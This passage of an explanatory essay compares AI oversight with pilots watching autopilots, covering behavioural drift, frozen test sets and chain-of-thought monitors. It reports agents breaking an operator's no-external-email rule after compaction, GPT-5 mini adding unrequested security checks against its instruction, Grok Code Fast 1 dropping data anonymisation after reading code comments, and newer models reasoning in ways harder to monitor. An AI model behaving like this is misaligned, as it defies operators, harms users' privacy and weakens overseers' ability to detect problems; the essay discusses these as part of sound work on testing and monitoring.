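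Compaction, in which software summarises an agent's working record, can cause such a failure. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. While the rule remained in the record, the agents never broke it in 189 runs. After compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of another 189 runs. The summaries often left the rule out, but when they kept it, the agents continued to obey it. Violations also fell to zero when the software restored the original rule after each summary, which in effect gave the agents a fixed reference.

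The rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often agents drift in ordinary work, because the pressure was artificial and the results become outdated quickly. Less than a year after Arike and colleagues' report, a later report found that newer models resisted the same pressure almost completely.

### Why an AI overseer can have a harder job than a pilot

One bad answer from a language model is weak evidence that the model has gotten worse. A pilot can check the altimeter against an assigned altitude, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and one of the 2025 Claude faults could spoil the answer to a request that had worked a moment earlier. One missed scratch was similarly weak evidence of a decline for the people in Tan and colleagues' inspection experiment.

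Many cases also have no agreed correct answer. A program that crashes is plainly faulty, but nobody can say exactly how encouraging a reply to a nervous user should be. OpenAI's rules against flattery gave its staff a standard, but without a test for flattery they could not measure how well the model met it.

Physical limits eventually expose most failures in flight, though often too late. Eastern Flight 401 descended until it hit the ground, and the autopilot on Flight 006 reached the limit of its control authority. An AI system could become less cautious or less honest for years without reaching any such limit. Some of its errors would still be noticed, for example when bad code broke a product. Anthropic's misrouting initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests, and it became obvious only because an unrelated change made it much more common. Without that change, it could have continued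 for much longer.

A slow change of values may be even harder to recognise, because each step can look acceptable or even welcome. In Saebo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini broke its instruction by adding security checks. Many reviewers would have approved of each check, but the agent was no longer doing what its operator had asked. Drift does not always make a model more cautious, since comments in the code persuaded another model, Grok Code Fast 1, to stop anonymising personal data.

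It is less certain that overseers' standards would shift along with the system. Gino and Bazerman's experiment, the best known on gradually worsening conduct, is no longer reliable evidence. The picture experiments show that people's memory of a scene can change along with the scene, but judging whether an action is acceptable is a different task. A direct test would show reviewers the same questionable output after either a gradual decline or a series of good outputs, and pay them only for accuracy.

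The time left to recover also differs. A pilot may have seconds, whereas OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. But restoring a model does not undo the effects of advice people have already followed or faulty code they have already released.

### What an AI overseer can do that a pilot cannot

AI developers who have kept an old version of a system can use it to repeat a recent task almost exactly, whereas a pilot cannot refly the last hour with last month's autopilot. OpenAI's Codex team ran the same tests on successive versions of its program and compared the exact input that reached the model across several months of software changes. The team found one small difference, two extra line breaks, and concluded that it did no harm.

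Running the old and new versions side by side avoids the moving baseline, because nobody has to remember how the old one behaved. It can also reveal differences too small for a person to notice. Suppose a model completes 70 per cent of its tasks and an update lowers this to 67 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about 3,800 attempts by each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. A computer can often run and mark all 7,600 attempts without help, which is more than any reviewer would read.

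Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a slow decline. If a developer accepts any loss of less than 2 percentage points, ten releases that each lose 1 point would all pass, and the model would end up 10 points worse. If the developer instead compared every release with the same early version, the loss would reach the limit by the second release. Developers usually make this comparison with a frozen test set, a collection of tasks and marking rules that stays the same from one version to the next.

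Frozen tests can still miss a lot. OpenAI's tests did not cover flattery. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep answers short without finding a problem, and found a 3 per cent drop only when it ran a broader set of tests during its investigation. Its lost-reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. The 2025 misrouting happened on the live service, so tests run elsewhere could not have found it. Anthropic decided afterwards to test its production systems continuously.

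| What changes | What a frozen test can show |
|---|---|
| The work people give the system | Little, because the test still uses the old tasks |
| The model or its settings | A decline in any behaviour that the test covers, if it runs on the same system as customers use |
| An agent's conduct during a task | A decline only if the test tasks last as long as real ones |
| The overseers' standards | Nothing directly, though overseers can mark old outputs again |

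The last row suggests an easy check. A manager could slip some of last year's outputs into a reviewer's queue and compare the new marks with the old ones. If the new marks are higher, the reviewer has probably become more lenient.

The scoring method also has to stay constant. Saebo and colleagues scored the agents' code by searching it for fixed patterns, because verdicts from another AI model were less consistent. Fixed patterns work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program anonymises data, but not for tone or judgement. If the test tasks get into the training data, scores can rise without the system improving.

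Logs are another fixed reference, but overseers cannot always read them. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected those users but made the 2025 faults harder to reproduce. Customers may have saved old answers, but they can rerun an old version of the system only if the developer still offers it.

### Monitors that can drift too

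Tests sample a system's behaviour, while monitors check it during real use. Many monitors read a model's answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

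A monitor could therefore raise fewer alarms either because a new model behaves better or because the monitor detects less of what the model does. In the second case, the overseer's reference would have drifted along with the system, as it did for the pilots with the faulty attitude indicator. Anthropic's researchers are trying to avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity directly. Some of the company's production monitors already use tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

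Developers could check for this kind of drift by planting known examples of bad conduct in each new model's traffic and counting how many the monitor caught. This would show whether the monitor had become less sensitive to familiar problems. It would be less useful if the new model misbehaved in ways unlike any of the planted examples.
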